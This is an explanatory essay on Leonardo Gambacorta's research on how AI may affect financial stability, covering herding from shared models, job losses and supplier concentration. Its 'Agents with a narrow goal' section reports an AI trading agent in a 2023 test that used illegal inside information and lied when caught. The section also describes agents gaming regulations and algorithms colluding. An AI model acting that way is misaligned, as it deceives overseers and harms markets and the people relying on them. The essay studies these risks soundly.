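# Leonardo Gambacorta on AI and Financial Stability

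## Who is Leonardo Gambacorta, and what is his argument?

Leonardo Gambacorta is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation in Basel that central banks own and use for meetings, banking and research. Since 2024 he has written a series of papers, most of them with co-authors, on how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect financial stability. He thinks AI makes lending, insurance, investing and payments more efficient, but that the same qualities that produce these gains could also make financial trouble spread faster and more widely.

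### Career and main texts

Gambacorta came to AI from banking research. According to his BIS staff profile, *Leonardo Gambacorta*, he ran the banking-sector unit (2004–2006) and then the money and credit unit (2007–2009) in the Bank of Italy's research department. At the BIS he headed monetary policy from 2010 to 2012, worked as a research adviser from 2014 to 2018, and led the unit for innovation and the digital economy from 2019 to 2024. He now heads the Emerging Markets unit.

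Most of Gambacorta's argument is in four texts. The first is Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024), *Intelligent financial system*, published in June 2024 as BIS Working Paper 1194. He wrote it with Iñaki Aldasoro and Vatsala Shreeti of the BIS, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Merlin Stein of Oxford. The second, "The AI supply chain", written with Shreeti, followed in March 2025. The third is Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a book-length report for the Centre for Economic Policy Research and IESE Business School. He presented the subject of its second chapter, AI and the financial sector, at a conference in Barcelona in March 2025. The fourth is Gambacorta (2025), *Inteligencia artificial y estabilidad financiera*, which he wrote alone, in Spanish. It grew out of a talk, Gambacorta (2025), *AI and financial stability*,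 in which he replied to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on 3 September 2025 at the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors system-wide risks.

The working paper, the talk and the Spanish article all carry a notice that the views are the authors' and not necessarily those of the BIS. Readers often miss this notice and cite the working paper as "the BIS view". The BIS sets out its own views in its annual report.

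Gambacorta's argument uses several terms from bank supervision. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads until the whole system stops working properly. Procyclicality is the tendency of finance to amplify the economic cycle. Banks lend freely in a boom, which feeds the boom, and cut back in a slump, which deepens it. Microprudential policy is supervision that keeps each institution sound, while macroprudential policy covers the rules and supervision that keep the system as a whole stable. A supervisor may find one bank's AI credit model excellent by microprudential standards but still have a macroprudential problem if forty other banks bought the same model.

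### Finance as information processing

In the working paper, Aldasoro and colleagues liken the financial system to the brain of the economy. It takes in information scattered among many people and firms and turns it into prices, which steer money towards some uses and away from others. If so, finance will be early to adopt any better way of processing information. Their examples run from the Sumerian abacus and the double-entry bookkeeping of medieval Italian cities to the IBM 650 computer of 1954. They sort modern computing into generations, each with its own gains and dangers. The table below is a shortened version of theirs.

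| Generation | Gains for finance | Problems for firms and customers | Dangers for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based systems | Automated trading, simple risk scores, fraud detection | Rigid models with few parameters | Herding, chain reactions of selling, sudden crashes |
| Machine learning | Better credit scoring, cheaper underwriting, use of new data | Opaque decisions, discrimination, cyber risk | Herding, dependence on a few outside providers, single points of failure |
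| Generative AI | Use of text and other unstructured data, customer service, automated advice | Hallucinations (confident falsehoods), privacy, market concentration | Uniform behaviour, bad decisions from short data series, effects of job losses |
| AI agents | Products that software designs, markets and sells by itself | Fraud, over-reliance, unforeseen interactions | Goals that diverge from what people intended |

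Herding, in which many firms make the same move at the same time, already appears in the first row, so by the authors' account it predates generative AI by decades. The systems in each later row are harder for a person to check. Rule-based systems were crude, but anyone could read the rules. A machine-learning model picks up patterns that nobody wrote down, so a loan officer may be unable to explain a refusal, and an agent also takes actions itself.

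The gains do not always lower prices for customers. Foucault and colleagues cite American evidence that online lenders with automated scoring process mortgage applications about 20% faster than other lenders. These online lenders charge 14 to 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than banks.

### Automaticity, speed and ubiquity

According to Gambacorta, three features make generative AI new. Automaticity means that a system can operate and make decisions with little or no human intervention. Speed means that it can process large amounts of data in fractions of a second. In the Spanish article, Gambacorta also includes the speed of adoption, noting that ChatGPT reached a million users in less than a week. Ubiquity means that the same technology is used across the whole economy. Nearly half of American households had used generative AI in 2024.

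Of these, automaticity is the least accurate description of finance in 2025. In the same article he writes that most applications in financial firms are copilots, tools that complement a human worker. High-frequency trading was also automatic and fast long before language models existed. Ubiquity has better support. In a survey by the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, 89% of financial institutions reported using generative AI in 2024. The argument therefore depends a good deal on how the technology develops, especially agents.

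He argues that these features create danger through three channels. The first is within finance, where models hallucinate, firms herd and attackers gain new tools. The second is the AI supply chain, where everyone else depends on a handful of companies for chips, cloud services and models. The third starts outside finance, with AI's effect on jobs.

### From lost jobs to bad loans

Borrowers repay bank loans out of their incomes, so if AI changes who earns what, it also changes who can repay, even at a bank that uses no AI. Aldasoro and colleagues give the 1920s as a precedent. They say farm machinery pushed more than 10% of the American workforce out of agriculture, and that mortgage defaults followed, which helped bring on the crisis of 1929. They cite no study for this chain of events, and it works better as an illustration than as evidence.

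Gambacorta describes two scenarios at opposite extremes and says the final outcome is hard to predict. In the "copilot" scenario, AI makes workers more productive and displaces few of them. Most studies he reviews find productivity gains of 10 to 55% on particular tasks, with the largest gains among less experienced workers. Junior software developers gained 21 to 67%, compared with 7 to 26% for senior ones. The main divide is then between people who can use AI well and those who cannot. Higher output makes debts easier to service. Some borrowers still lose their jobs, but he considers the consequences for financial stability limited.

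The disruptive scenario assumes rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can perform all the cognitive tasks humans can. The working paper describes several ways this could cause a financial crisis. Labour loses value relative to capital, so households that borrowed against their wages default. Revenue moves from established businesses to new ones built around AI, and the old ones default too.

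Interest rates then rise, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Research cited in the paper suggests that rates could rise by an order of magnitude. Borrowers who must refinance at such rates default, and banks take the losses. Government revenue also falls, because most of it comes from taxes on labour, and investors begin to doubt that governments can repay their debts. In *Good AI, bad for banks?*, a study from the Austrian central bank, Stefan Kerbl adds the cost of supporting the unemployed. He also argues that markets did not expect AGI soon when he wrote, because interest rates would otherwise have been much higher.

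In this sequence, defaults could spread even while output soars, because the people who owe the money are not the people receiving the new income. The outcome therefore depends heavily on policy. The paper forecasts household defaults "unless countervailing policy actions are taken", and a government could stop this sequence early by taxing the gains and supporting displaced workers. The speed of displacement also matters, since a worker who retrains over ten years may keep paying the mortgage, while one whose occupation disappears in eighteen months probably will not.

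Gambacorta reported in 2025 that expert surveys usually give even odds of AGI arriving between 2040 and 2060, while the forecasting platform Metaculus had a median of about 2033. The survey he cites, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, polled researchers in 2012 and 2013. He also cites prominent figures who expect AGI sooner. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expect it in 5 to 20 years, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts 2029. Kerbl notes that recent breakthroughs have led experts to shorten their forecasts. If the Metaculus median is roughly right, the disruptive scenario falls within the term of mortgages that banks are granting today.

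The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its annual report, found that AI had not yet displaced workers on a large scale. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a bulletin by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues published the following month, reports some early signs of displacement. Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, employment in the American sectors most exposed to AI grew about 0.8 percentage points less than in the least exposed. Unemployment rose by an average of 0.75 percentage points in countries that score high on the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness, and stayed flat in those that score low.

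I would not lean hard on either figure.

The paper measures a sector's exposure by the share of data scientists in its workforce, a rough proxy. Countries that score high on the index are mostly rich (Kerbl puts its rank correlation with income per head at 0.89), and rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides AI.

### Why countries would fare differently

Gambacorta gives two reasons to expect AI to affect countries unevenly. The first is that countries produce different things. Finance, health care, advanced manufacturing and information technology can use AI early, while economies that rely on farming, raw materials or traditional manufacturing will probably adopt it more slowly. The second is that countries differ in how prepared they are, including in their digital infrastructure, skills and programmes to retrain workers.

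With Giulio Cornelli, Daniel Rees and Frank Smets, he simulated AI's effect on output in 70 countries, 23 of them advanced. They assumed that AI would add 0.5% a year to American productivity for a decade, then adjusted that figure for each country's industries and readiness for AI. The 0.5% is a middle estimate, as the studies he cites range from 0.07% to 0.9% a year, and some go higher. The simulated effects on output differ widely between countries. For financial stability, the worry is a country with few industries and a thin safety net, where displaced workers have little to fall back on and loans go bad sooner.

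In *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026) later found large differences among emerging economies, not just between rich and poor countries. They argued that better infrastructure, skills and institutions would help emerging economies catch up. According to the July bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues, exporters of AI hardware such as Korea and Malaysia have gained from rising prices, while importers pay more. But exporters risk depending on a few firms. In Korea, five firms earned 43% of export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier.

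### If AI disappoints investors

Both of Gambacorta's scenarios assume that AI works. Kerbl compared five official studies, from the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the Financial Stability Board and the BIS (Working Paper 1194), and objected that none examined what would happen to finance if AI failed to deliver the expected returns. He credited the BIS paper as the only one of the five to consider the wider economy as well as finance.

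In his "AI winter", AI could keep improving and still earn little for its backers, because competitors copy it easily and prices fall. Shares in AI companies and their suppliers would then drop sharply. Banks and funds that hold those shares or have lent to the companies would lose money directly, and households whose savings had shrunk would spend less. Kerbl thought this unlikely, but wanted to know who was ultimately financing the boom.

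BIS economists took up that question in 2026. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) showed in *Financing the AI boom* that AI companies were moving from spending their own cash to borrowing. Private credit, which comes from specialised funds instead of banks, had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion for AI-related firms. They also noticed that lenders charged these firms about the same margin as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points against 6.1, while share prices implied exceptional profits. Either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the returns. The three economists still judged the danger to the economy and to financial stability moderate, partly because AI investment, at around 1% of American GDP, was no larger than the shale-oil boom of the 2010s.

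In March, the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* described "shadow borrowing", obligations that work like debt but are mostly off the companies' balance sheets, with banks providing funding lines to the vehicles involved. The BIS was more worried in its June annual report than in the January bulletin. It compared the boom with the railway mania of the 1840s and the dotcom years, and warned that disappointing returns could cause a long investment bust and a wider credit crunch. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* that the BIS stopped short of calling the boom a bubble.

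Gambacorta himself addressed Kerbl's topic in July, in a bulletin he co-wrote called *AI and the global economy*. The bulletin names over-optimistic expectations of AI as a key risk that could lead to overinvestment and weaker credit quality. It covers this risk briefly and refers readers to the annual report for the rest.

So the BIS answered most of the objection in its 2026 work, where it identified the borrowers, many of the lenders and how falling share prices can make credit scarcer. It has not yet given the likely size of banks' losses, which will be hard to estimate while, as it reports, the terms of many deals are poorly disclosed and banks' exposure to private credit funds is growing and opaque.

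## How could AI make financial firms act alike and deepen booms and busts?

Gambacorta's other worry is that financial firms with similar data and models may end up buying and selling at the same time. This risk starts inside finance, whereas job losses and disappointed investors would affect banks from outside. Aldasoro and colleagues explain how it could happen in a short section of the 2024 working paper, starting with a crash that happened without AI.

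### The crash of 1987

In October 1987 American share prices had their biggest one-day percentage fall ever. Many institutions were using "portfolio insurance", in which computers automatically placed sell orders once prices fell below a set level. This was a sensible way for a single fund to limit losses. But selling lowers prices, so the first sales triggered other funds' sell orders, which pushed prices lower still.

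Suppose one fund sells when an index falls to 95, another at 93 and a third at 90. A dip to 95 triggers the first sale, which pushes the index down to 93 and triggers the next. The falling price links the funds even if none of them knows the others exist. Aldasoro and colleagues, citing the presidential task force that investigated the crash, attribute it "in large part" to this kind of chain reaction.

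### From similar data to similar trades

Machine learning could produce the same pattern, and the first reason the working paper gives is shared data. Collecting data is cheaper at scale, so a few producers, such as big technology companies, supply many of the large datasets. If two banks train their models on the same records, the models will tend to learn the same patterns and have the same blind spots.

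Firms may also use similar optimisation algorithms, the procedures that search for the best forecast or portfolio. The paper calls this "model herding" when it is unintended. Two funds with different data may still sell on the same day if both their algorithms cut risk whenever prices become volatile. The paper cites Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who considered model herding a main cause of the hedge fund crisis of August 2007. Firms also become more alike when they buy from the same suppliers.

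Closer network links are the least developed part of the argument, as Aldasoro and colleagues say only that such links may create new ways for the system to fail. Their point about opacity is stronger. Even the bank that owns a complex model may not know what would make the model sell, so supervisors may discover how similar these models are only when all of them act.

Generative AI extends the problem from trading desks to customers. Many banks will probably build their advice services on the same few foundation models, large general-purpose models that firms adapt to particular tasks. If six banks' chatbots run on one model, savers who ask them whether to sell their shares may get much the same answer.

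Language models also let firms use new kinds of data, such as news reports and social media posts, which often have a short history. A lender that began collecting online reviews in 2015 has none from the 2008 crisis. Its model may forecast well in ordinary years but badly in a crisis, and other lenders using the same data would misjudge the same crisis.

### Ten banks and one model

In an example with invented numbers, ten banks each face a 5% chance that their model gives a false signal to sell. In one case, the models err independently. In the other, all ten banks use the same model and receive the same signal.

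| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks that err | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one bank errs | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that three or more err | 1.2% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten err | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

The last figure for independent models is 0.05 multiplied by itself ten times. When banks share a model, errors occur on fewer days, but on those days every bank sells. A market can usually absorb one bank's mistaken sale but may not absorb ten. Microprudential supervision would miss the difference, because each bank's error rate is 5% either way.

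Even a shared model that errs only 1% of the time would make all ten banks fail together once in a hundred cases, and its accuracy gives each bank a good reason to adopt it. Real banks fall between the two columns because they adapt models differently and have staff who can overrule them. The overlap between banks' errors matters more than each bank's error rate, and it is much harder to measure. The example also leaves out the price effect of 1987, in which one bank's sale can trigger sales at banks that use quite different models.

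### Copying others or sharing a mistake

"Herding" can mean that traders ignore what they know and copy the crowd, or that many traders use the same model and make the same mistake without looking at one another. These two behaviours need different evidence. Gambacorta's argument about AI depends mainly on shared mistakes, but the best-known experiment tests copying.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, replacing the original 32 professionals from London financial institutions with language models. They tested four models, two from Anthropic and one each from Meta and Amazon. In the experiment, eight traders can buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100, at a price that starts at 50. Each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees what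 earlier traders did. Before learning their signal, traders state what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one, which shows who would make the same trade either way.

When everyone knew that there was news about the asset, a trader's own signal was always the best guide. The language models followed it in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. The models traded the same way regardless of their signal in 9% of decisions, always against the crowd, compared with 19% for the professionals.

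Cipriani and Guarino had also designed a version in which copying other traders can be profitable. In that version, the market maker, who sets the price, is unsure whether any news exists and so adjusts the price slowly. The models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. The models never herded, although herding would have been the best choice more than a third of the time.

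The models acted independently partly because they failed to learn from other traders. In one round, a series of sales had driven the price down to 15.52. A model deciding what to do after a bad signal chose to buy, because it worked out a value of 30 from the signal alone and ignored what the earlier sales implied.

Hansen and Lee then told the models when herding would maximise their profit. In the version with uncertain news, the models now herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A bank would want the higher payoff, so the models given this guidance may better represent how firms would use AI. But Hansen and Lee knew when herding would maximise profit only because they had designed the market, and no bank has that information.

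They state that the risk of everyone using the same model is not their subject, but one of their side tests bears on it. When they changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. Traders who all relied on the older model would have lost money together without copying one another. All four models tested are now well out of date, and newer ones may not make this mistake, but copies of a model will tend to share its weaknesses.

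### Runs on a simulated fund

Economists at the European Central Bank (ECB), the Bundesbank and two universities came closer to testing shared models in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026). They simulated mutual fund investors deciding whether to redeem their shares. The fund fails in a weak economy whatever the investors do, and it survives in a strong one even if everyone redeems. In between, the outcome depends on how many redeem, so each investor has to guess what the others will do.

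Some of the investors were Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error and repeat whatever has paid best. All of them redeemed, even when the economy was strong and they had no reason to. The paper attributes this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Redeeming gave a small, certain payment, while staying sometimes paid nothing. Every default during training lowered the algorithms' estimates of the value of staying, until they always redeemed.

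In experiments by Anand and colleagues, investors run by language models never redeemed their investments when the economy was strong. When the economy was neither strong nor weak, identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, and some redeemed while others stayed invested. When each model received its own imprecise information about the economy, their predictions became more alike and they took the same action.

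The Q-learning result supports Gambacorta's argument, since identical algorithms learned the same costly behavior. The language-model result weakens the simple version of the ten-bank example, because a shared model can give different answers when a question has no single right one. How much each result matters depends on where firms use these systems. Reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning, is common in algorithmic trading, while language models have so far been used more to advise retail investors.

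### Simulated and real markets

Other experiments let language models trade with one another over many rounds. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices stayed near the asset's fundamental value in a type of market where human traders often create bubbles. But the models' strategies varied less than people's, and their final portfolios were more alike.

Later work suggests that the calm is less reliable. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that fourteen frontier models reproduced human habits such as selling winners too soon, holding on to losers and expecting price trends to continue. These habits affected prices, although the researchers could change the habits by changing the models' instructions. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that behaviour in its simulated markets varied so much that it was hard to predict whether a bubble would form.

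Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Sabkha and Jbir, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Herding and Systemic Fragility in Financial Markets*, studied the daily share returns of major American financial firms from 2010 to 2025. They inferred herding when returns bunched together and measured AI adoption from the text of annual reports. On average, adoption did not increase herding, but in falling markets herding was significantly stronger when adoption across the sector was higher, particularly after 2017.

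Gambacorta would expect this pattern, with little sign of trouble until markets are under stress, but it is weak evidence for his mechanism. Annual reports show how much firms write about AI, which may differ from how much they use it. Bank share prices reflect what investors think of the banks, so they can move together even if the banks' own models have little in common.

### Lending that follows the cycle

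Whether AI deepens booms and busts (procyclicality) is a separate question from whether it leads firms to make the same mistake. Gambacorta's own evidence on procyclicality, from China and Italy, is mixed.

Credit follows the economic cycle partly because banks often lend against property, so a shop owner can borrow more when house prices rise and less when they fall. This amplifies booms and busts, an effect economists call the financial accelerator. In *Data vs collateral* (2020), Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues asked whether lending based on data instead of property would weaken this effect. They studied more than 2 million Chinese firms that borrowed from MYbank, an online lender belonging to the technology company Ant Group, between January 2017 and April 2019. About 47,000 of these firms also had secured bank loans, and 120,000 had unsecured ones.

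Where house prices were 10% higher, secured bank credit was about 5% higher, unsecured bank credit about 2% higher and MYbank credit about 1% higher. Once the researchers controlled for other influences, they found no significant link between MYbank's lending and house prices. It followed each firm's sales and "network score", a measure of how well connected the firm is within Ant's payment system.

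Two of the five authors worked for Ant Group, which they disclose, and they say the company had no influence on the content. The sample is a bigger limitation. The median MYbank loan was about $975, compared with $42,400 for a secured bank loan, so the results may not carry over to the larger loans that feed property booms. The 28 months also include no national housing slump. Sales fall in a recession too, often at many firms at once, so a lender that watches sales could cut credit to all of them together.

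*Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025) examines how AI affects long-standing ties between banks and firms in Italy. A bank that has known a client for years tends to charge more in good times, when the client cannot easily move elsewhere, and to offer more support in bad times. The study covers 124 banks and 170,645 firms in 2019 and 2020, before and during the Covid-19 crisis. Nine of the banks used AI to assess borrowers at the start, and 14 did by the end.

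During the crisis, banks without AI increased lending to long-standing clients by 1.36% and cut their interest rates by 9 basis points, while banks with AI did not significantly change either. A longer relationship with the main lender was associated with a 5% rise in a firm's total term loans (loans for a fixed period) during the crisis, but only a 2% rise if that lender used AI and provided half of the firm's credit. The effects on investment and employment were smaller.

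Before the pandemic, AI banks offered long-standing clients better terms than other banks did. During the pandemic, the terms at the two kinds of bank did not differ significantly. Other banks' clients got an improvement that partly made up for their worse treatment earlier, and AI banks' clients did not. The study does not find that AI banks abandoned their clients, but the change still matters for financial stability because extra credit does most good when the economy is shrinking. The Italian government was also guaranteeing many loans in 2020, so a crisis without such help could turn out differently.

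In both studies, lenders that use AI pay more attention to the individual borrower and less to the state of the economy. This weakens a force that amplifies the economic cycle in China but one that softens it in Italy. The overall effect on procyclicality therefore depends on which kind of lending AI replaces. Neither study measures whether AI lenders make the same mistakes as one another.

### Agents with a narrow goal

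AI agents raise a further problem because they act on their own conclusions. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that a highly capable agent with a single goal, such as profit, will ignore anything it wasn't instructed to consider, including financial stability. Adding regulations to its instructions may not help, because it could become extremely good at following the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose. For example, if a rule limits the risky loans a bank may report at the end of each quarter, an agent could sell the excess on the last day and buy it back the next morning. Human bankers know such tricks too, but copies of one agent at many banks might find the same loophole and use it on the same day.

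The paper cites an early example from a 2023 test by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues. A language model acting as a stock trader in a simulation had to make profits. It used inside information, although it had been told this was illegal, and lied about it when caught. This single contrived test of an early model shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be today.

More recent research has found related behaviour in simpler systems. In simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025), which Hansen and Lee describe, trading algorithms that learned by trial and error coordinated their trades and earned more than they would have by competing. *Machine Spirits* adds that language models trying to maximise their earnings can use sophisticated methods, which may make markets more volatile.

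In an appendix, Aldasoro and colleagues ask whether the 2008 financial crisis would have been worse if AI agents had already been part of the economy. They consider how agents might have affected each of the six main causes identified in earlier research. They expect that agents would have had little effect on two of them, poor risk-sharing and weak oversight of rating agencies, but could have eased or worsened the other four.

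| Cause of the 2008 crisis | How agents might have helped | How they might have harmed | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor risk assessment | By using more information | By making similar, biased or manipulated assessments | How alike the agents are and how they interact |
| Complexity that hampered oversight | By assisting regulators | By adding complexity | Whether supervisors can see what agents are doing |
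| Close links between institutions | By spotting the links early | By interacting in ways nobody understands | Effective oversight, or ways to halt trading |
| Badly aligned incentives | By serving the public better than financiers did | By serving it worse | Whether developers can align agents with human goals |

The authors conclude that widespread use of agents could make such a crisis worse, mainly because they judged in 2024 that the world was far from meeting most of these conditions. Firms were building AI on similar data, most systems were opaque, and alignment was largely unsolved. The exercise includes no simulation or probabilities, so its conclusion depends on those judgements.

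Firms acting alike was already a problem in 2008, when many investors relied on the same few agencies to rate mortgage securities. An AI agent that flagged those ratings as doubtful in 2006 could have protected its own bank. Protecting the whole financial system would have required agents at different banks to reach their conclusions independently, because a single model that accepted the ratings would have misled every bank using it.

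## Why do a few AI suppliers and cyber attacks worry him?

Even banks that want to reach their own conclusions need chips, computing time and models, and a handful of companies sell most of them. Gambacorta worries that a problem at one of these companies could affect hundreds of financial firms at once. Having so many clients also makes a supplier an attractive target for attackers.

### Five layers of supply

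In *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025) divide AI production into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications. Different forces favour large companies in each layer.

Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for training and running AI models. It had a head start because the GPUs it designed for video games happened to suit AI. It also bundles its GPUs with CUDA, its own programming platform. CUDA has become the industry standard and runs only on Nvidia's chips, so a customer who buys from a rival may have to rewrite software.

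Cloud companies rent out computing power from data centres, which cost so much to build that small rivals struggle to enter the market. Customers also find it expensive to leave. In their column *Big techs’ AI empire*, Gambacorta and Shreeti cite research on "egress fees", which customers pay to move their data elsewhere. The large companies charge more than the transfer costs them, and more than smaller competitors charge. They also sell bundles of services at a discount, and some of their software works only on their own platforms.

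Gambacorta's Spanish article puts the combined cloud market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about two thirds, while his policy brief with Shreeti puts it at nearly three quarters. Both figures come from the original paper, which Conversable Economist's *The AI market ecosystem* (2025) quotes at length. The lower figure is their share of the whole cloud market, with Amazon at 31%, Microsoft at 24% and Google at 11%, or 66% in total. The higher figure, nearly 74% in 2023, covers only "infrastructure as a service", the rental of basic computing power, which matters most for AI. The policy brief leaves out that qualification.

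Gambacorta and Shreeti give no market share for training data. Developers have relied mainly on public text, images and video, but fresh public material is running short. Google, Meta and Microsoft have private data from services such as Gmail, Facebook and LinkedIn. It is uncertain how much this helps them, because each new batch of data may improve a model less than the last.

Foundation models look more competitive, with over 300 on offer from 14 firms. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-4 earned 69% of all generative AI revenue in 2023. Training a leading model can cost more than $100 million upfront, and exclusive deals are a further obstacle to competition. According to the 2025 policy brief, OpenAI had to rely solely on Microsoft's cloud, and Amazon's investment in Anthropic came with a similar condition. These terms may well have changed. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh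 and Shreeti, February 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as building up computing capacity through partnerships and investment deals.

In applications, users attract more users, and early entrants benefit most. ChatGPT had 60% of chatbot visits in 2024, despite many similar products.

Some of these figures are now old, so the table also includes later evidence from Frost and colleagues and from Rodríguez Fernández (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, a study for the Spanish research foundation Funcas. The deal shares cover large listed American technology companies and show where they are investing, not their share of sales.

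| Layer | Gambacorta and Shreeti's figure | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia: over 90% of GPUs | Nvidia: about 92% of data-centre GPUs (2025) |
| Cloud computing | Top three: 66% of the whole market, nearly 74% of infrastructure (2023) | Top three: about 64% of the whole market (2025) |
| Training data | None | Large US companies: about 30% of deals in data tools (2020–24) |
| Foundation models | GPT-4: 69% of revenue (2023) | OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier, Chinese models catching up (early 2026) |
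| Applications | ChatGPT: 60% of chatbot visits (2024) | Large US companies: 33% of deals (2020–24) |

The leading suppliers of chips and cloud computing have barely changed, while the leading model developers have changed within two or three years. Gambacorta and Shreeti anticipated this, writing that the ranking of model developers could shift rapidly. A bank will probably depend for longer on the companies that supply the chips and cloud computing behind a model than on the model's developer.

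### The cloud-model-data loop

Large technology companies work in several layers at once, and Gambacorta and Shreeti think success in one helps them in the others. A company with its own cloud has the computing power to train better models. People use those models and generate data, which the company stores on its cloud and uses to train the next model. Gambacorta and Shreeti call this the "cloud-model-data loop".

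Large technology companies reinforce this concentration by investing in AI firms. In 2023, they provided 33% of the capital that AI firms raised, and 67% of what generative AI firms raised. Frost and colleagues used American companies' annual reports to count how many of the five layers each company worked in. The average rose from two in the early 2000s to between three and four in 2020–24.

The loop does not explain everything. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier with little cloud business of their own, which suggests that owning a cloud isn't decisive, although both needed backers that owned one. Rodríguez Fernández puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at $13 billion and cites a large commitment of computing power from Amazon to Anthropic. Gambacorta and Shreeti say the loop's strength depends on how good the companies' private data are, how strongly users attract other users, and how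 much extra data still improves a model.

Frost and colleagues acknowledge that competition between the largest companies is currently fierce. But they cite research by Martin Beraja and Francisco Buera, who found that innovative industries often start with intense competition and become concentrated after many firms leave. If AI follows that pattern, the current choice of models may not last.

A technology company can also compete with the banks it supplies. In his Spanish article, Gambacorta warns that such a platform can promote its own financial products at the expense of the firms that depend on it. He uses China to show how powerful such companies can become. Alipay and Tenpay dominate mobile payments there, and customers cannot pay from one to the other.

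### Outages and shared errors

The simplest danger is that a shared supplier stops working. Gambacorta's examples are a large data breach, a software error and an attack on a foundation model that many institutions use. Each would make the supplier a single point of failure, meaning that its breakdown would disrupt all the firms that depend on it.

Suppose a dozen banks check payments for fraud using a model on the same cloud service, and the service fails. Each bank must either hold its payments or send them unchecked. If most banks hold them, companies waiting for the money cannot pay their own bills, and banks that were expecting funds have to borrow just as many others do too.

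Something similar happened without AI in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Rodríguez Fernández uses that outage as a benchmark for one of his scenarios.

A supplier can also cause trouble while its service runs perfectly, if its model leads all its clients to the same bad decision. Protection against an outage may not help here, because a bank that switches to a backup cloud running the same model will make the same mistakes. Banks with different models could judge independently, but they would still all stop work if they shared one cloud and it failed. A shared error can go unnoticed until a crisis, unlike an outage, which is obvious within minutes.

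### How much do financial firms depend on them?

Some of the best figures are in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB brings together financial authorities from the G20 economies and elsewhere. The report's case study on suppliers of generative AI uses Gambacorta and Shreeti's five layers.

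The most detailed data come from British surveys. In 2024, outside companies implemented 33% of financial firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model suppliers made up 44% of the suppliers that firms named, up from 18%. The top three cloud suppliers accounted for about three quarters of cloud use. In Switzerland, many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside suppliers for AI, and over 90% of the firms using AI had chatbots from AI companies.

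The 44% reflects how often firms named a supplier, so a model that drafts emails counts as much as one that approves loans. British firms rated only about 16% of their externally supplied AI uses as highly material. The FSB found that financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and had apparently made little use of it in critical operations so far. On this evidence, losing an AI supplier in 2025 would have been only a nuisance for most banks. But dependence is likely to grow. Gambacorta cites an industry survey in which 94% of institutions expected to use more AI from outside suppliers in the near future.

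To judge whether a supplier could endanger the whole system, authorities need to know how many clients it has, how critical its service is and how easily clients could replace it. They know much less about the last two. The FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Few respondents tried to assess how critical AI services were, and those that did tended to rely on the financial firms' own judgement. The FSB saw little evidence that authorities were studying in depth whether firms could switch suppliers.

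Indirect dependence is even harder to trace. A bank may buy fraud-detection software from a small vendor, which uses a large company's model, which runs on Nvidia chips in another company's data centre. The bank may have a contract only with the vendor. The authorities generally survey financial firms but not the AI suppliers, so they miss much of this chain.

In a study that the FSB cites, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that some investors already rely on the chatbot when they trade, but effects like these are far from threatening a bank.

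### Would banks be safer on their own?

Large suppliers can spend far more on security than a typical bank, and the FSB lists better cyber and operational resilience among the benefits of using them. A small bank with ageing servers would probably have fewer outages after moving to a major cloud. Spreading work over many suppliers makes a bank's systems more complex and harder to manage.

This is a good argument for the individual bank. For the financial system, the effect is the same as when ten banks share a model, in that failures become rarer but hit everyone together. Whether that is better overall depends on how long an outage lasts and whether clients can work without the service, both of which authorities have trouble measuring.

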